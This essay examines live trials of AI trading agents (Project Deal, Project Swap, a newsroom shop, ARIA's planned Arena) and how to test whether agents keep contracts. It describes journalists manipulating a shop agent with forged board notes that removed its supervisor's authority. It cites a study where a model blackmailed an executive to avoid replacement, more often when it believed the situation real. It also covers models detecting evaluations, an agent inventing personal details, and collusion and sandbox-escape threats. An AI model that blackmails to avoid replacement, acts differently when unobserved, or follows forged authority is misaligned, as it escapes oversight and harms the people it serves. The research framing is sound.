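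Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants learned which one after they took a survey about all four. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

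The stronger model did better on most objective measures:

| Measure | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per participant | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher, not statistically significant |

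A gap of $2.50 is large because the median price was only $12. In the market that counted, the average participant made about five deals. At that rate, a participant with the weaker agent would lose roughly $14, not counting the deals the agent failed to make.

Participants didn't seem to notice, rating the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). But an average near 4 can hide unfair deals, because ratings of 1 and 7 average to 4. Of the 28 participants who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. This is weak evidence either way, because if 61% of people really did prefer Opus's results, a test on 28 of them would detect it only about one time in six.

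All the evidence about Haiku comes from markets in which nobody exchanged anything. This protected participants from losing money because of the secret comparison, and other testers could do the same. The study's best-known finding is therefore about simulated deals over real belongings.

The agents could not break a deal. Anthropic had promised participants that the agreed exchanges would take place, people brought their items in and swapped them in person, and the gift cards settled the payments. Sellers also had a social reason to hand over their items, because the buyers were their colleagues. Project Deal therefore tests whether agents can find and agree on deals, but provides almost no evidence about whether they would carry them out.

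### Swapping books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor to try to get everyone one they would enjoy.

Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could compare the agents' judgement with theirs. Ten books make 45 pairs, and an agent agreed with its principal about which book was better on 61% of them, or about 27. Guessing would have got 22 or 23 right. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but at that accuracy a participant could still easily end up with a book they didn't prefer.

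The agents traded well with the information they had, but they knew too little about their principals, and this caused most of the market's shortfall. A similar lack of information may explain why one agent in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A commitment device can't fix this kind of failure, and may make it worse by holding both parties to a deal that neither wants. To measure how much of a shortfall is due to missing information, a tester can repeat the market with each person's true ranking in the agent's instructions and attribute any remaining shortfall to the trading.

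Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model made more difference than the instructions. Project Deal's results had suggested the same. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1 and wasn't statistically significant.

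The reruns show how much results vary with the same people and books, but not how much they would vary with other people. We also don't learn much about breach from the swap. The participants were colleagues and supplied the books themselves, so an agent probably had nothing to withhold.

### A shop whose customers wanted to break it

Participants in both markets had little reason to cheat, but a smaller trial in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom had real opponents. It grew out of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which the company and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month.

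According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), which retells the *Journal*'s own report, nearly 70 journalists dealt with the newsroom shop through Slack. They twice talked the agent into cutting every price to zero, first by persuading it to embrace its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of its AI supervisor. The agent also ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and gave them all away.

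The forged notes are an attack on the mediator. The supervisor was there to stop bad decisions, but its authority depended on documents that a customer could forge. A better supervisor wouldn't have helped if the shop's agent would accept any notice that the supervisor had been dismissed.

The trial also shows that a starting balance doesn't cap losses. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* reports that the shop began with $1,000 and finished more than $1,000 in the red, so somebody must have let it spend money it didn't have.

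Even here, the shop failed its owner without breaking any contract with its customers, because it changed its prices before it sold anything. To test commitment, a tester could have the shop take paid orders for later delivery. Other customers could then try to talk it into giving away the goods it had promised.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several agents operate competing vending machines. Testers can use it to study collusion as well as bargaining and coordination. If the agents agree to fix prices, testers can let the agreement run to see how long it lasts, whereas in a newsroom trial real customers would pay the higher prices.

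### The Arena planned for 2027

The UK agency ARIA is preparing a much larger trial as part of a programme worth nearly £50 million. The programme's web page, *Scaling Trust*, describes an Arena in which AI agents will run organisations in a small physical economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. The prize pool is several million pounds.

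ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design and expects to open it in early 2027. It has published an initial specification for comment and is registering teams, but there are no results yet.

ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), an earlier plan from March, explains how the scoring might work. In each challenge, several agents receive a task and a set of security policies, such as not leaking certain data. ARIA would score each agent on utility (whether it completed the task) and security (whether it respected the policies), and plot the two scores on one graph to show which agents stay secure by avoiding everyone. Secondary scores would cover cost and performance across different challenges. A red team would succeed only by making another agent violate its policies, and ARIA would enter its own standard agent and standard red team for comparison.

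The March plan was to open a digital Arena in October 2026 and add physical challenges later, so the timetable has changed and the scoring may have too.

Under that scoring, a broken contract would count against an agent only if one of its policies required it to keep contracts. Otherwise, a profitable breach could raise its utility score without changing its security score. ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis* (2026) uses contracts as a model to explain what the programme should produce, so such a policy would suit the Arena. The organisers could then report breaches separately from leaks.

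#### A prize can work like a bribe

The March plan tentatively set aside £250,000 per quarter for the active challenges and £1 million per season for a grand prize. This money gives teams a reason to take part, but it comes from outside the deals the agents make with one another.

Suppose a challenge pays £50,000 to the most successful organisation and nothing to the rest. An honest organisation has a 20% chance of winning, and breaking one contract late in the quarter would raise that to 30%. The breach is worth £5,000 in expected prize money, even if the contract was only for a £20 delivery. A £100 deposit is large for a £20 delivery, but it won't deter the breach. The prize has the same effect as adding £5,000 to the bribe B in the shipping game.

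Disqualification works better because a team loses more by it when the prize is larger. If the organisers catch half of all breaches, the team's expected prize is £7,500 after a breach and £10,000 without one. In this example, disqualification deters the breach if the organisers catch more than one in three breaches.

A team could also enter several organisations and sacrifice the rest to benefit one of them. ARIA's plan lists false identities on the leaderboard among the threats to the Arena itself, along with agents that break out of their sealed environment, theft of other teams' code, and attempts to overload the system. A contract between two organisations that secretly have the same owner isn't evidence of coordination, so the organisers need to know who owns each one.

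### Do agents behave differently when a deal is real?

A live trial would be a better guide to an agent's behaviour if the agent kept its promises in tests but not in deployment, or the other way round. An agent could only do this if it could tell the two apart.

Models can tell tests from real use fairly well. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models more easily recognised tests in which an agent carries out a task, which is the kind that matters for commitments. The models studied date from early 2025, and newer ones may be better at this.

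There is also some evidence that the distinction affects behaviour. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 had the chance to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers didn't assign those beliefs, so something else about the runs may explain part of the gap. Blackmail is also very different from failing to ship a parcel, but the gap is large enough to justify testing whether agents' beliefs about what is real also affect whether they keep their promises.

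To check whether agents behave differently when a deal is real, a tester can use a method that experimental economists use with people. The tester tells every agent that some share of the deals, chosen at random, will be carried out with real goods. The tester varies the share among 1%, 25% and 100%, and keeps the promise each time. If the breach rate changes with the share, the agents are responding to the chance that the deal is real. Telling half the agents that a deal is real and half that it is simulated would make some of the statements false, and an agent that has learned to expect false statements in tests may ignore them all.

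To see whether real stakes change what people do, the tester has to vary what the principals know about the stakes before their interviews. The tester could tell half of them that their deals will count and the other half that theirs won't. Project Deal can't show whether stakes have this effect, because all four markets used instructions from the same interviews.

An agent may not treat a real deal as real. In Project Deal, two agents arranged for one participant to spend a day with another's dog, which later happened. While arranging it, one agent apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the agent was playing a person chatting online. An agent that invents a house move might also invent a delivery date that its partner relies on, so the tester should count false statements about performance separately from broken promises.

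#### Whether simulations predict live results

Anthropic compared Project Deal with two earlier studies of negotiating agents. Like Zhu and colleagues, it found that stronger models get better prices. It also found that bargaining instructions hardly matter, which is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed. Different participants, goods or prompts could explain the difference, so it doesn't show that simulations mislead.

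A live market of 69 colleagues is also too small to show whether agents would do worse among thousands of strangers. Bansal and colleagues found that agents in Microsoft's simulated marketplace could do well under ideal conditions but did worse as the market grew. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to serious failures across a system, and that very little is known about how agents behave in complex real settings.

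The most direct way to test a simulation is to use it to forecast a live trial. Before the trial, the tester runs the same agents, contracts and instructions in simulation and records the expected breach rate, prices and losses. If the live results differ, the tester changes one feature of the simulation at a time, such as the attackers or the delivery delays, until the two agree. The adjusted simulation then has to predict a second live trial, because matching known results is much easier than predicting new ones.

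### How far to open the test economy

Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, classify economies of AI agents by whether somebody designed them and by how separate they are from the human economy. They call an economy permeable if it isn't well separated, and expect that without deliberate design a large and highly permeable one will emerge. The trials differ a lot in this respect:

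| Trial | What is real | Contact with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench Arena | Nothing | None |
| Project Swap | Books | Colleagues only |
| Project Deal | Belongings and gift cards | Colleagues only |
| Newsroom shop | Stock and money | Suppliers and nearly 70 journalists |
| ARIA's Arena (planned) | Products, services, payments and prizes | Buyers, competing teams and paid red teams |

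A separated economy protects outsiders, but it also keeps out the bribes and unexpected attackers that a live trial is supposed to attract. If the economy is open, a failure could harm someone who never agreed to take part.

The operator can let money and goods into an economy before letting any out. Project Deal let real goods in, but each participant had a budget of only $100. If outsiders can deposit money but not withdraw it, they can still pay for sabotage but have no reason to steal. Allowing withdrawals of up to $50 attracts thieves while limiting what each can take, provided that one person can't open many accounts. If losses jump when withdrawals begin, the economy was safer before because nobody could take money out.

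### Letting agents breach without ruining anyone

Escrow is safest when the operator takes both items before the agents negotiate, but this makes breach impossible. To study breach, the operator should hold money instead and leave the agents free to withhold the goods.

If one point in the worked example is worth $10, the contract costs each party $2 and the deposit is $40. The operator could guarantee that a principal whose agent keeps its contracts will never end up with less than the $10 it would have had without signing. If the agent ships and its partner withholds, the principal is left with −$2, so the operator owes $12. If the enforcer also wrongly takes the agent's deposit, the operator owes $52, but $40 of that is the deposit, which it already holds. The guarantee therefore costs the operator at most $12 per deal, or $2,400 for 200 deals.

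Participants need to know about the guarantee of compensation to give informed consent, but knowing about it gives them less reason to instruct their agents carefully. The agent doesn't need to be told, and if it counted on the compensation it might sign agreements with anyone. Its instructions can be to maximise its result before any compensation, as long as the trial scores it that way.

The newsroom shop's losses suggest that the spending limit should be set in the payment system, where no message to the agent can change it. The operator should also decide in advance what will end the trial, such as a total loss, harm to someone outside the trial, or an agent using a system without permission.

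But stopping after a loss distorts the results. Suppose each deal has a 1% chance of losing $1,000, so the true average loss is $10 per deal. If many testers each stopped at their first loss and divided it by the number of deals they had made up to then, their estimates would average about $47. A tester can reduce this bias by completing the planned number of deals with simulated money and reporting the simulated deals separately.

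A clean record on $10 deals is poor evidence of how agents will behave in $1,000 deals. Each increase in deal size should therefore begin with simulated attacks at the new size, followed by a few real deals that the operator could afford to lose entirely. If every amount in the contract grows a hundredfold, the guarantee costs up to $1,200 per deal, so $2,400 covers only two deals. Insurance could cover more, but an insurer needs to estimate how often agents default, and the trials so far provide hardly any data on that.

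**Consent and oversight.** Participants should know the most they could lose and who will read their agents' messages. If the operator has to conceal something, such as the difference between models in Project Deal, it can ask participants to consent in general terms and explain the details afterwards. Suppliers and customers who haven't agreed to take part shouldn't bear losses. ARIA's March plan includes a committee that would give independent opinions on matters like disclosing weaknesses and changing the rules of a challenge.

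**Legal responsibility** is less settled. Anthropic says that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf don't yet exist. That is too sweeping, since ordinary contract law may still apply where a known company stands behind the agent, but it may be unclear who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. ARIA was open to sharing liability with the Arena's builder, or to protecting the builder from claims over attacks that followed the rules, but noted that this might not always be possible.

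Written terms can settle much of this beforehand. They should name the person or company that each agent's signature binds, list the permitted attacks, and state who covers which losses. The acquittal in the Ethereum case shows what can happen without such terms. For a breach in a live trial to have legal consequences, the operator has to write the promise down and tell the agents about those consequences.
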